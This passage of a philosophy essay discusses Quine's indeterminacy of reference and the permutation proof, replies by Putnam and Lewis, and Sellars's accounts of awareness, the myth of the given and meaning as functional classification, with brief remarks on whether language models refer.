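3. *"Some".* "Some *x* is such that …" is true if at least one object fits the blank. An object *d* fits it under the ordinary interpretation if and only if *f*(*d*) fits it under the shifted one. Since *f* reaches every object in the domain, there is something that fits in the one case exactly when there is in the other. "Every" needs no step of its own, because "everything is F" means "it is not the case that something is not F".

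A complete sentence has no free variables, so it has the same truth value under both interpretations. There are six such shifts for three objects, counting the one that moves nothing, so six interpretations agree on every sentence. The same reasoning holds for any number of objects and predicates, and the proxies need not be objects of the original kind. Quine cites the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which shows that one can reinterpret a suitably formalised theory to be about only the whole numbers. He adds that nobody could have arrived at our science under that interpretation.

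The shift changes what the words refer to but not the circumstances in which each sentence is true, so behaviour does not expose it even when the facts change. Suppose Mama wakes and Fido falls asleep. The shifted predicate "is asleep" applies to *f* of whatever is asleep, so it now applies to Tabitha, whom "Fido" names under the shift. "Fido is asleep" therefore becomes true when Fido falls asleep, and anyone who assents to it on seeing a sleeping dog can go on doing so.

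Such a shift is possible even when the world has no symmetry. In our example, one of the three is asleep, another is chasing and the third is being chased, and no rearrangement of them preserves those facts. The proof still works because the shift changes what the predicates apply to as well as what the names refer to.

An irregular structure narrows what the words could refer to, sometimes to one option, but only if something fixes the meaning of some predicates. If "is asleep" must keep meaning *asleep*, *f* has to leave Mama where she is, though it can still exchange Fido and Tabitha. If "chases" must keep its meaning as well, *f* cannot move anything. If Fido and Tabitha were chasing each other, *f* could still exchange them with both predicates fixed. Programs that match images with words without being given any matched pairs use irregularity in this way. They start from a measure of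 similarity among the images and another among the words, and both measures are held fixed.

### From undetected to nonexistent

The proof shows that assent and dissent leave many interpretations open, but that alone doesn't mean that none of them is the right one. Quine thought a clear hypothesis about hidden processes in nature was either true or false whatever the evidence. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George 2014) explains why he treated reference differently. For Quine, to claim that another speaker's "rabbit" refers to rabbits is just to propose pairing her word with ours in a translation that fits her behaviour. On this view, if several pairings fit equally well, no further fact makes one of them the right one.

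So the conclusion that there is no fact about what a word refers to depends partly on a view of what claims about reference are. A philosopher who thinks reference is a natural relation between words and things, as fatherhood is a relation between people, can accept every line of the proof and say that behaviour fails to reveal the relation. She then has to explain what the relation is.

Many philosophers answer that the link between a name and its bearer is causal. On this view, "Fido" refers to the dog because dogs, not cats, lead people to say it. In a series of works from 1977 to 1981, Hilary Putnam, Quine's colleague at Harvard, used arguments like the one above against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passed every test we could ever apply might be false. When critics appealed to causation, he replied that a causal account of reference is just more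 theory, because we can reinterpret its sentences, including the words "causes" and "refers", along with all the others. If we add "Fido prompts people to say 'Fido'" to our description of the small world, the shift makes "Fido" name the cat, Tabitha, but it also makes the predicate "prompts people to say 'Fido'" true of her, so the sentence stays true.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The constraint requires the right interpretation to assign to "Fido" the thing that in fact prompts its use, rather than to make a sentence about causes come out true. The shifted interpretation makes the sentence true but violates the constraint, because Tabitha does not prompt anyone to say "Fido". Lewis granted that Putnam could still win the debate by asking what gives the words of each new answer their reference, since any answer will itself contain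 words. But an account can be correct even if its defender loses an argument conducted by those rules.

Lewis is right that Putnam's reply works only against someone who believes that we make words refer causally by stipulating or intending that they do. Putnam did believe something close to that, and Lewis quotes him: "We interpret our languages or nothing does." Putnam did not accept the wild indeterminacy himself but took it to refute metaphysical realism, as PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* notes. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he later maintained that the argument contained no mistake, but that some assumptions behind it, nearly universal since Descartes, had to be given up.

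Causal relations may not be enough to settle what a word refers to. They easily rule out an interpretation on which "London" names a distant star. They have more trouble ruling out cosmic complements, because the universe minus Tabitha the cat contains the light that bounces off her and the brain of the person who says her name. A causal theorist has to explain why the cat is the relevant cause and her surroundings are not. Quine's original example, "gavagai", is harder still. Williams points out that whatever stands in a causal relation to a rabbit normally stands in one to its stages and undetached parts too, so a causal constraint does little to settle which of these the word refers to.

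Lewis held that what a word refers to depends partly on the things available to be referred to. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, such as the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature, and Lewis thought these were more eligible, to varying degrees, for words to refer to. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents against making our beliefs true. The shifted "is asleep" does badly by this standard, because whether it applies to Fido depends on whether Mama is sleeping.

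This handles the permutations well, but it is less clear that a whole rabbit is more eligible than one of its stages. Lewis allowed that a word may refer indeterminately to two candidates that are nearly equally eligible, and "rabbit" might be such a word. A deeper problem is to explain why natural boundaries should constrain what people mean. Lewis finds it incredible that an ideal theory could not be false, so he concludes that there must be some constraint on reference that we do not impose ourselves, and that eligibility is the best candidate. This argument will not persuade philosophers who do not think reference has to be determinate, such as Donald Davidson. According to Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, Davidson treated reference as a theoretical device whose only function is to help state when sentences are true, and he accepted that there is no fact about what our words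 refer to.

Causal theorists and Lewis concede that assent and dissent do not settle what a word refers to, but they contend that something else does. Only Evans tried to settle reference from the pattern of use, and he also needed the principle that simpler interpretations are better.

### The speaker's own words

Quine said without qualification that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, which looks inconsistent with his views on interpretation. George imagines an English speaker called Smith, who uses every word exactly as Quine does. Quine holds that one could correctly interpret Smith's "rabbit" as referring to something other than rabbits, and Smith could say the same about Quine's.

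George's solution is that Quine is answering two kinds of question. A claim about Smith's word is a claim about how to translate it, and several translations will do. When Quine speaks of his own word, he is using English rather than translating it. Any English speaker will agree at once that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, just as she will agree that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine calls this taking the home language at face value, and writes that "rabbit" denotes rabbits, "whatever they are". Bas van Fraassen similarly thinks that Putnam's argument stops seeming paradoxical once we consider the people who use the language, and that we don't need Lewis's metaphysics.

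George removes the contradiction, but he concedes a lot with "whatever they are". The sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true under the ordinary interpretation and under every shifted one, if "refers" shifts too, so asserting it doesn't rule out any of them. Smith can assert it about his own word with equal right, and so can a computer program that prints English sentences, if its output counts as assertion. It is reasonable to take one's language at face value when talking, but doing so doesn't pick out a relation between a speaker and rabbits that other users of the word might lack.

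George instead criticises Quine's account of the evidence for translation. Translators are supposed to start from assent and dissent, which Quine requires to be publicly observable, so he cannot define assent as inner agreement. He once identified it with activity in the muscles, including those of speech, but people who ask each other questions do not observe muscle fibres. George concludes that Quine has no satisfactory account of assent. If he is right, Quine has not specified the behaviour that all good translations must fit. The permutation proof still holds, because the permutation preserves the truth values of sentences however speakers show that they accept them.

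### Learning a meaning when there are infinitely many candidates

Psychologists often cite "gavagai" for a different problem, that of how a child can learn what a new word means when it could mean any of infinitely many things. In *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014) analysed this problem mathematically and found that the child can learn the word's meaning.

Their ideal learner hears a word repeatedly. On each occasion some possible meanings occur to her, and she strikes out any meaning that fails to occur to her every time. The model rests on two assumptions: the right meaning always occurs to her, and each wrong meaning has some chance of not doing so. Number the wrong meanings in order of plausibility, and let the *m*th occur to her with probability *a*ₘ = *c*/*m*^γ, independently on each occasion. It survives *t* occasions with probability *a*ₘᵗ,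 so the probability that she has eliminated all of them is the infinite product

(1 − *a*₁ᵗ)(1 − *a*₂ᵗ)(1 − *a*₃ᵗ)…

If *c* = 0.99 and γ = 0.01, plausibility falls off so slowly that the millionth wrong meaning still occurs to her about 86 per cent of the time, and on an average occasion she considers infinitely many. Even so, the product approaches 1 as *t* grows. The time she needs depends almost entirely on the most plausible wrong meaning. All but a fraction ε of learners succeed within roughly ln ε / ln *c* occasions, which is about 690 when ε is one in a thousand. Blythe and colleagues asked only whether the time is finite, and did not ask whether a child has that long. If plausibility falls off even more slowly, logarithmically, success in a finite time is no longer certain.

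They then relaxed the first assumption. In simulations, a learner who keeps a single guess and revises it when it fails can still find the right meaning even when that meaning occurs to her less than half the time, as long as it occurs to her more often than any other.

The result shows that words can be learned despite infinite uncertainty, contrary to common belief, but it does not refute Quine. Blythe and colleagues accept that a learner who works by elimination can never separate two meanings that always go together, and they take that to be Quine's main point. To deal with this, they suppose that learners find "rabbit" more plausible than "undetached rabbit parts".

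That supposition is about the learner. Undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so if she rules them out, it is because on some occasion she did not think of them. A creature that naturally thought of rabbit stages, and only occasionally of whole rabbits, could settle on stages by the same procedure. With suitable adjustments to "same" and the plural, it would use the word just as she does. The model also includes a right meaning from the start. It describes how a learner could find that meaning, whereas Quine doubted that anything makes one of the candidates the right one. His doubt differs from the sceptical worry about rules, which is whether anything in a speaker's past makes her next use of a word correct.

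### What follows for machines

The permutation proof shows that a language model's words would fit together just as well if its "rabbit" applied to the complements of rabbits. Someone may use this to argue that language models don't refer to anything, but the proof applies equally to that person's own words. If Quine is correct that behaviour is the only evidence for what words refer to, indeterminate reference cannot by itself distinguish machines from people.

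If one of Quine's critics is correct, what settles the reference of a machine's word depends on which critic it is. If there is a causal constraint on reference, the machine's connection with rabbits would matter. Lewis's eligibility might help settle the reference of a machine's word as much as a person's, because rabbits are eligible referents due to what they are like, whoever is using the word.

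Quine's argument leaves one difference between people and text-only models. However one reinterprets "rabbit", a person still says "There's a rabbit" when light from a rabbit reaches her eyes, whereas light never prompts a text-only model to produce a sentence. This is a difference in discrimination, that is, in what prompts whole sentences. Anyone who concludes from it that people refer and machines do not still has to explain why reference should depend on discrimination.

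## Sellars on responding to a thing and being aware of it as something

An iron filing swings towards a magnet whether the magnet is red or green, a bar or a horseshoe. If someone heats the magnet until it loses its magnetism, the filing stays where it is. So in one legitimate sense, the filing responds to the magnet as a magnet, not as a red thing or a horseshoe. In *Behaviorism, Language and Meaning*, Sellars discusses this filing along with a rat that has learned to jump at triangles (paragraphs 75 to 77 and 101 to 109). The rat responds to triangles as triangles in the same sense. An experimenter could confirm this by changing the size, colour and position of the figures.

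In this causal sense, "as" only identifies the property that affects the response. Sellars distinguishes this sense from awareness-as, which is taking a thing to be of some kind. Nobody thinks the filing takes anything to be a magnet. So if a psychologist tells us that a rat responds to triangles as triangles, we can't yet conclude that it is aware of them as triangles.

The difference shows up in mistakes. A walker can take a stick to be a snake, but whatever the filing responds to as a magnet, in the causal sense, is a magnet. If the rat jumps at a triangle with rounded corners, someone restricted to the causal vocabulary will conclude that the rat responds to roughly triangular figures, and will have no reason to add that it made a mistake.

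The comparison with the filing shows that the rat's training doesn't establish awareness, but this doesn't show that the rat lacks awareness. The same is true of the child in Quine's account when she first says "red". Quine defined perceptual similarity by sameness of response, so it describes her only in the causal sense.

### A place on the map

Sellars says in paragraph 105 that a response to a thing counts as awareness of it as something only if the response belongs to a system by which the subject maps its surroundings and locates itself on the map.

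A rat that jumps whenever a triangle appears gives no sign of meeting this condition. But suppose the same rat is in a room it has explored, with food behind a door marked with a triangle. If someone puts it down by the window, it runs left to the door, and from the opposite wall it runs right. If a box blocks its usual path, it goes round. If it has just eaten, it stays where it is. The triangle's effect on its behaviour now depends on where the rat and the door are and what the rat wants, and no single movement counts as its response to triangles.

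The condition doesn't mention language. It excludes the filing and the thermometer, and it also identifies more exactly what is missing in the parrot's case. A real parrot can find its way back to its perch, so it may well have a map. But its squawk of "That's red" isn't connected to that map if the bird never does anything differently because of it.

The condition is only a minimum, so Sellars doesn't have to say that everything that meets it is aware of something. A robot vacuum cleaner can build a map of the floor and mark its own position on it. Someone who denies that the robot is aware of the sofa as an obstacle can accept paragraph 105, but has to say what the robot lacks.

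### The myth of the given

Sellars's best-known argument that awareness takes more than response is the one in his 1956 lectures against what he called the myth of the given. Roughly, this is the idea that some knowledge comes to us just by our having an experience, and supports the rest of our knowledge without needing any support from it. He began with philosophers who thought that what we are immediately aware of are sense contents, such as the red patch in someone's visual field when she looks at a tomato. Sellars argued that these philosophers were inclined to believe three things that cannot all be true:

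- A. Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn to sense red patches.
- C. People have to learn to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

If sensing a red patch needs no learning (B) and already amounts to knowing that it is red (A), then some knowledge of kinds needs no learning, which contradicts C. Giving up any of the three claims has a drawback. Giving up B would separate sense contents from the ordinary tickles, itches and feelings they were supposed to include. Giving up C would contradict the empiricists' own belief that classifying things takes learning and perhaps even the use of symbols. Giving up A means that sensing is not a kind of knowing, though knowledge may depend on it.

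Sellars thought the theory confused two different things. One is a sensation, which a scientist might postulate to explain why a person can seem to see a red triangle when none is there. A baby can have the sensation without even seeming to see that something is red and triangular. The other is knowing that something is red, which can serve as evidence. Because it makes no sense to call a sensation false, philosophers came to regard it as an especially secure piece of knowledge. Sellars replied that, in that case, it makes no sense to call a sensation true either.

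The same mistake can enter an account of how words attach to things. Anyone who says that a child comes to associate "red" with red things because she notices that they are alike assumes that she was already aware of a likeness. One can avoid this by saying that the association forms without her noticing anything. This leads to what Sellars called psychological nominalism, the view that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts, and even of particular things, "is a linguistic affair". Quine's account of a child's first words avoids the mistake, because his learner is disposed to treat red things alike but need not notice that they are alike. Sellars also held that mere association is far too crude an account of even the simplest concept.

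Two pages later he describes psychological nominalism more cautiously, as mainly the denial that anyone is aware of "logical space" before learning a language or independently of it. Logical space is the ordered scheme of particular things, kinds and facts in which adults locate what they encounter. This version allows that a baby may be aware of her surroundings in some simpler way, whereas the claim that all awareness is linguistic implies that she is aware of nothing. His later work fits the cautious version much better.

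Neither version equates thinking with talking. The 1956 lectures end with a story about people who speak but have no concept of an inner thought. A genius called Jones supposes that they act intelligently even when silent because unobservable episodes, modelled on speech, go on inside them. His neighbours learn the theory, then learn to report such episodes in themselves. In the story thoughts are real inner episodes, but people form the concept of a thought by extending what they already know about speech. Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* examines the story in detail.

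### What it takes to report that something is green

Sellars still had to explain how someone can know just by looking that a thing is green. Unlike "2 + 2 = 4", which is credible whoever says it, "This is green" is credible only on certain occasions. Explaining this credibility by saying that the speaker follows a rule for using "green" would reintroduce the given. Someone who follows a rule, and does not merely behave in a regular way, acts because she knows or believes that the circumstances call for it. She would have to be aware that the thing is green before she applied the word, and this wordless awareness would need an authority of its own.

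Sellars therefore starts from the thermometer view and asks what it lacks. Suppose a speaker tends to say "This is green", aloud or to herself, if and only if she is looking at something green in standard conditions, such as daylight. He sets two further conditions that her report must meet before it expresses knowledge:

- The report must have authority. It does if one can infer from her making it that something green is there.
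- She must recognise that authority. She has to know that reports like hers are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions.

A well-trained parrot could meet the condition of authority, since that requires only reliability. The speaker must also recognise that her report has authority, which Sellars calls the decisive hurdle. He insists that a practical knack for telling colours apart is not enough. She needs the concept of green, the concept of saying "This is green" and some idea of which conditions are standard. To know even one particular fact by looking, she also needs general knowledge of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y". Traditional empiricists held the reverse, that we first observe particular facts and then generalise from them.

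An opponent will object that this leads to a regress. The speaker presumably learned from earlier observations that her reports are reliable. But those observations could count as knowledge only if she already knew that her reports were reliable, which required still earlier observations, so she could never have begun.

As part of his reply, Sellars places knowledge in the space of reasons (section 36), so whether a report expresses knowledge depends on what the speaker can justify when she makes it. When she makes the report, she must know that on various past occasions she said "This is green" and something green was there, but she need not have known this on those occasions.

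This stops the regress, but it requires her to remember now that something was so, although she did not know it then, which is an unusual kind of memory. It is also too demanding if she must recall particular occasions, since hardly any adult remembers calling something green at three. A more plausible requirement is that she knows she can tell what colour things are, partly because other people would have corrected her if she couldn't.

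Other philosophers reject the recognition condition altogether. In 1973, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong used the thermometer as a model of knowledge that doesn't rest on inference. On his view, a person has such knowledge if laws of nature tie her belief to the fact, as they tie a good thermometer's reading to the temperature. A four-year-old who sees milk on the table can then know that it is there without having any thoughts about her own reliability. Armstrong's verdict on the child is more natural than Sellars's. But his account starts with a belief, so dropping the recognition condition doesn't answer Sellars's question about awareness-as. Armstrong still has to explain why the child believes that there is milk on the table while the thermometer believes nothing.

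### From knowledge to concepts, and from concepts to reference

The argument so far concerns knowledge. People who use it to show that parrots or machines do not refer to anything need several more steps, and Sellars did not supply all of them:

1. To call a state knowledge is to place it in the space of reasons. *Sellars states this in section 36.*
2. Someone who knows by looking that a thing is green must recognise what makes her report reliable. *Sellars argues for this in section 35, though in section 36 he says only that "something very like it is true".*
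3. Nobody can have the concept of green without having many other concepts. *Sellars states this in section 19. He argues there that saying "green" at the right moments is not enough, because the speaker must also know which conditions are right for judging colours.*
4. Taking something to be green, even mistakenly or as a guess, requires the concept of green and therefore a place in the space of reasons. *Sellars holds that awareness of kinds and facts depends on language, but readers such as McDowell and Brandom extended the phrase "space of reasons" from knowledge to thought in general.*
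5. Referring to a thing requires taking it to be something or other. *His readers supply this. He comes closest to it when he includes particular things among what we can be aware of only through language.*
6. So a creature or machine that only discriminates does not refer. *This is his readers' conclusion.*

The move from knowledge to thought is less secure than it looks. An electrician in a dark cellar guesses that the wire in his hand is the green one. He can't justify the guess and doesn't know that it is true, but he does think that the wire is green. So a condition on knowing, such as recognising one's own reliability, isn't automatically a condition on thinking. Thinking does still seem to require understanding, since the electrician knows that if the wire is green it isn't red, and that a torch would settle the matter. This supports the claim that concepts come in groups, so step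 4 rests on section 19 and very little on the more famous section 36.

The move from concepts to reference is weaker still. A girl on a beach points at something half-buried in the sand and asks "What's that?" She refers to it without knowing whether it is an animal, a plant or a piece of a boat. A defender of step 5 can answer that she at least takes it to be a thing lying over there. But this only locates the object in relation to her, which is what Sellars required when he spoke of a map in paragraph 105. To connect this to the space of reasons, the defender would have to show that a creature must be able to reason about things in order to locate them, and the room with the marked door suggests that a rat can locate things without that ability.

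### Learning a first language

Besides the regress about evidence, Sellars faced one about rules, which Tripodi reconstructs from a 1954 paper. Learning a word seems to mean learning to obey the rules for using it. A child who obeys a rule must grasp it, either as a sentence or in some wordless way. If she grasps it as a sentence, she must already understand the language it is stated in, and she would have had to learn that language by obeying its rules. Grasping the rule wordlessly doesn't avoid the regress, because Sellars regarded thinking as an activity with rules that people must learn.

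He avoided the regress by describing how training can make people's behaviour conform to a rule they don't know. A small child says "orange" in front of something orange, and her parents, who know the rule, applaud. After enough applause, she regularly says "orange" in front of orange things. She isn't deliberately following the rule, but she doesn't conform to it by accident either, because her parents used it to train her. Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour and thought that most speech is of this kind. He called the child's transition from the orange thing to the word a "language-entry move".

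This explains how a child can join people who already speak, but not how the first speakers began, since nobody trained them with a rule in mind. Sellars could appeal to natural selection there, as he later did in discussing bees.

Tripodi has two objections to Sellars's psychology. First, Sellars assumed that a child must learn the rules of thought, but many people since Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) have taken such rules to be innate. If they are innate, the wordless half of the regress never starts. Second, Sellars, like Skinner, explained how children learn words by conditioning. Tripodi cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who concluded in 2000 that conditioning, association and imitation do not explain how fourteen-month-olds learn even simple words. On this view, the child first needs a set of related conceptual and social abilities, which psychologists sometimes call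 a theory of mind.

Tripodi argues that the story of Jones survives, because as a thought experiment it only has to be logically possible, and because a child's early theory of mind is tacit. But this defence doesn't extend to claims about real children. If Bloom is right that a child needs conceptual abilities to learn her first words, not all awareness is a linguistic affair. The cautious version of psychological nominalism might still be true, since those early abilities may fall well short of a grasp of logical space.

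### Maps without grammar

By 1981 Sellars accepted that there could be awareness before language. Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellarsʼ Theorie mentaler Repräsentation aus Sicht der neueren Debatte*, traces Sellars's notion of a "representational system" to his book *Naturalism and Ontology* (1980), where it is central to his account of how minds relate to reality. Sellars sketched the notion further in *Mental events* (1981). In passages that O'Shea quotes in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*, Sellars describes such systems as "cognitive map-makers". He says that natural selection can produce them and genes can transmit them, as with bees, and that humans undoubtedly have a primitive one from birth. He calls the idea of innate abilities to be aware of something as something "perfectly intelligible".

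O'Shea explains that Sellars called the simpler of these systems Humean, after David Hume's theory that ideas follow one another by association. When a dog hears its lead jingle and runs to the door, one representation has led to another in a way that resembles an inference. The more advanced systems, which Sellars called Aristotelian, contain something equivalent to "not", "all" and "some". The dog may expect a walk, but it would need an Aristotelian system to represent that there are no walks on Sundays.

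Sellars's central claim is that a system without grammar can both refer to things and characterise them. For example, a dot's position on a map identifies a town, and the dot's size shows how many people live there, although the map contains no separate word for "large". Sellars invented a notation called Jumblese on the same principle. In O'Shea's example, a name in bold represents its object as blue, and a name in italics represents its object as red. A capital letter represents the object as triangular, and an old German letter represents it as square. Writing one name beside another represents the first object as larger. "The red and triangular object *a* is larger than the blue square *b*" can then be written with two letters. Sellars concluded that separate subjects and predicates are a superficial feature of referring and characterising, though they make negation and generalisation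 possible.

If a bee's map can refer to a flower bed, reference doesn't require a place in the space of reasons. So someone who denies that a machine refers to anything because it can't justify what it says is relying on Sellars's readers and contradicting his last papers. But in those papers Sellars also held that a representational system is always an organism that perceives, infers, remembers, wants and acts, however primitively, and that its states couldn't refer to anything if it didn't do all of these. This may be a reason to exclude the robot vacuum cleaner, which acts but arguably wants nothing.

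Innate awareness of things as being of certain kinds sounds like what Sellars had denied in 1956, so it is fair to ask whether he had returned to the given. Akagi, in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, reports a related worry, that Sellars could not extend his theory of meaning to states of cognition without accepting a special form of the myth of the given, and defends him against it. The simplest defence is that a bee's map has no authority. The bee can't cite it as evidence and nobody else does, so it isn't knowledge that could support other knowledge. Sellars can still claim that people must learn to know that a thing is of a certain kind, as long as innate awareness-as falls short of knowledge. But he must give up the claim that all awareness is linguistic, unless "awareness" there meant only awareness of logical space.

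### Infants and crows

Xu and Carey's experiments give some support to the later view. The ten-month-olds in them could distinguish two toys by place but not yet by kind. The strong version of psychological nominalism implies that these infants are aware of nothing, which is hard to believe. It is less certain whether they meet the condition in paragraph 105, because measuring how long an infant looks at a stage doesn't show that she has located herself in relation to it.

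Some birds may be capable of more than Sellars allowed. In *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, Nelson uses a test called relational matching to sample. An animal sees a sample card with two identical shapes, such as two squares, and has to choose between a card with two circles and a card with a triangle and a cross. The circles are correct because they match each other, as the squares do. If the sample shows two different shapes, the card with two different shapes is correct. Neither choice repeats a shape from the sample, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same shape again.

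Nelson argues that an animal can't solve this task just by having representations whose structure corresponds to that of its surroundings, which Sellars called picturing. It must also be aware of the abstract relations same and different, so Nelson concludes that the crows and amazon parrots that have solved such tasks have these concepts. If he is right, the birds have the awareness of resemblance that Sellars said in 1956 depended on language.

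The conclusion holds only if the birds had no easier way to solve the task. A card with two identical shapes also looks less varied than a card with two different ones. A bird sensitive to the degree of variety could match cards by it, as it might match them by brightness, and would then be responding to sameness only in the way the filing responds to magnetism. To exclude this, an experimenter would have to change how varied the cards look while keeping the relation between the shapes fixed. Even if the birds passed that test, they would have shown that they grasp two relations, but not that they can give or recognise a reason.

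### McDowell and Brandom

The two most influential readers of the 1956 lectures both make the space of reasons central, but they disagree about what experience contributes to it. John McDowell reads the lectures as reforming empiricism rather than rejecting it. He emphasises section 16, where Sellars says that experiences contain propositional claims. When a woman looks at a green tie in good light, her experience already presents the tie as green, so it can give her a reason to believe that the tie is green. She can have such an experience only because she knows many other things, so it is not the given of the old empiricists.

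McDowell worries in *Mind and World* (1994) that if the world affected our thinking only as a magnet affects an iron filing, our thoughts could not be right or wrong about anything outside them. He accepts that animals are perceptually sensitive to features of their environment, but denies that they have the kind of experience that gives a person reasons.

Brandom's account does not require experience of this kind. On his reading, an observation report needs only a reliable response like the parrot's and a grasp of inferences, which the parrot lacks. He also relaxes the second condition on knowledge. The speaker need not know that she is reliable, as long as whoever credits her with knowledge considers her reliable. This account accommodates Armstrong's four-year-old more easily than Sellars's could, provided the child has some grasp of what follows from there being milk on the table.

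Sellars's own account of perception lies between them. deVries (2011), in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, describes its two components and examines McDowell's attempt to undermine it. For Sellars, seeing that a tie is green involves both a nonconceptual sensation and a conceptual response to the tie. McDowell thinks that a nonconceptual sensation cannot help explain how experience gives us reasons. Sellars can reply that it doesn't have to, because he posits the sensation to explain why the tie looks the way it does and what causes the conceptual response.

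O'Shea agrees with readers such as McDowell and Brandom that talk of justification cannot be reduced to description, but objects that they discarded Sellars's whole account of mapping and picturing. Other philosophers whom Sellars influenced, including Ruth Millikan and Paul Churchland, developed that account as a scientific theory of representation and gave priority to biology. O'Shea holds that Sellars wanted both the irreducibility of justification and a scientific account of representation. On the evidence of the 1981 paper, he is right, and the rat in the explored room is a good test. McDowell and Brandom can both say what the rat lacks compared with a person without using the idea of a map, but Sellars needed that idea to explain how the rat differs from the filing.

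## Sellars on what meaning and reference are, and Quine's answer

Sellars accepted that a bee's map can refer to a flower bed, but he denied that "refers" stands for a relation between a symbol and a thing. To hold both views, he needed to explain what people do with words and what they are doing when they say what a word means.

### Three kinds of move

A woman looks out of the window and says "It's clouding over." She adds "So it's going to rain" and then "I'll bring the washing in", and walks out to the clothes line. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, finds three kinds of move in any language, and she has made all of them:

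- In a *language-entry* move, a speaker responds with suitable words to something she perceives, or to a state of her own. The clouds prompt the woman's first remark.
- In a move *within the language*, she passes from some words to others in a pattern of valid inference, as from the clouds to the rain.
- In a *language-exit* move, she responds to her own words by acting. "I'll bring the washing in" takes her out of the house.

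She need not speak aloud. For the purposes of the theory, Sellars equates thinking that it will rain with candidly saying so or being just about to, and supposes that children acquire a kind of switch that lets them keep such remarks to themselves. He admits that this is "radically oversimplified", and he does believe in inner thoughts, as the story of Jones shows. But if he explained the meaning of words by the thoughts behind them, he would still have to explain how the thoughts came to mean anything.

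Inference helps give words their meaning, as well as putting that meaning to use. Entry moves can't give "and" its meaning, since nothing in a speaker's surroundings prompts the word. Sellars thought they weren't enough for whole sentences either. He imagines Tom, who utters "It is not raining" but is also disposed to say, in all seriousness and when the weather matters to him, "It is raining and it is not raining." It would be absurd to report that Tom has said it is not raining, because he has only made the noises. Sellars concludes that avoiding certain combinations of words matters even more to meaning than producing the right ones.

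On Sellars's account, speech differs from parroting in that a speaker's utterances fit with one another and with the circumstances. He rejects the idea that the speaker also has some wordless knowledge of what they mean.

This does not yet settle which inferences belong to a word's meaning. Sellars lists "Lightning, so shortly thunder" among the things a child learns to say. Suppose someone has seen lightning only from a great distance and has never connected it with thunder. If every inference people draw from "lightning" is part of its meaning, she means something different by the word than others do, and people who know different amounts of physics also mean different things by it. If only some of the inferences count, Sellars has to say which. Quine ran into the same difficulty when he could find no experiment to separate what speakers mean by "rabbit" from what they know about rabbits.

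### What someone says who says what a word means

Sellars's answer depends on his analysis of sentences such as this one:

(1) "Und" in German means and.

Sentence (1) seems to relate two things, a German word and its meaning. Sellars begins with the word. He takes (1) to be about the many "und"s that people write and say, rather than an abstract "und" of which these are copies. When a zoologist says that the lion is tawny, she means that lions are tawny, not that some abstract lion is. In the same way, (1) means that the "und"s in German mean and.

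The last word of (1) is odd because it isn't joining anything to anything. It is on display, as a word in quotation marks is. Yet adding ordinary quotation marks would change what the sentence says. A Finn who knows neither German nor English could learn that "und" means the same as "and" and still have no idea what either word means, whereas (1) gives the meaning to anyone who can use "and". Sellars therefore invented a special kind of quotation, which he wrote with dots. An •and• is any item in any language that functions as "and" does in ours. Sentence (1) becomes:

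(2) "Und"s in German are •and•s.

The verb "means" has become "are". Someone who asserts (2) classifies the German word by its function, much as someone who points at a bottle top on a chessboard and says "That's a pawn" tells us how it moves and what it can capture, without relating it to a further object, the Pawn. Just as the chess remark is useless to a listener who doesn't know chess, (2) is useless to one who can't use "and". One could in principle list the rules for "und" instead, but Sellars thought hardly anyone could do so in practice.

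"*Dreieckig* stands for triangularity" looks more like a report of a relation, because "triangularity" looks like the name of something outside language. Sellars compares it with "The pub is the poor man's club." Nobody takes that for a claim that two objects are identical. It means that pubs are poor men's clubs. He reads "triangularity" as another way of talking about •triangular•s in general, so that the sentence about "dreieckig" also reduces to a classification:

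(3) "Dreieckig"s in German are •triangular•s.

Sellars thinks we have this second form of words because it connects the classification with truth. To say that triangularity is true of *a* is to say, roughly, that sentences made by suitably joining a •triangular• to an •a• are true.

People often asked Sellars what he gained by getting rid of triangularity if he then had to believe in functions, roles and rules. He replied that he had got rid only of a picture, in which the word "triangularity" labels an eternal object, and that the word still has a correct use.

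Jobs can be more or less alike. A bishop is more like a castle than like a knight, and the bowler in cricket is like the pitcher in baseball. Suppose Germans used "oder" only where both alternatives might hold, and we used "or" only where they could not both hold. Sellars says we could still class "oder"s as •or•s for some purposes, but should refuse to for others. He treats "triangular" in Euclid's geometry and in Riemann's the same way. This approach also covers the woman who never connected lightning with thunder. Her word is a •lightning• if we want to know what she saw, but perhaps not if we are discussing atmospheric electricity. There may be no way to classify her word independently of our purpose, in which case no particular inference is essential to the word in every context.

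### Classification and relation

Calling a man a father classifies him, and he belongs in that class because he is related to a child. Likewise, saying what a word means classifies the word, but its meaning may still involve a relation to things. Part of the job of "rot" in German is to be what speakers say in response to red things, so nobody can describe that job without mentioning red things.

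The objection is stronger for names. Sellars holds that "Sokrates"s in German are •Socrates•s. He acknowledges the temptation to say that their job is to refer to a certain Greek philosopher, but warns against tying the semantic notion of reference too closely to the act of referring to something for another person's benefit. The warning is fair, but it doesn't explain what the job is. "Plato" is a name with the same grammar, so what distinguishes "Socrates" from it must be which sentences containing "Socrates" people accept and how they came to accept them. Those facts trace back, through many copyists, to people who met Socrates.

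I think Sellars's best reply is that the relations are real but too varied to be reference. Red things prompt "rot" directly, and a long chain of texts connects "Sokrates" with a man in Athens, but "und" has no such connection to anything. Since we say what each word means in the same way, we can't be reporting one relation that all three have to something.

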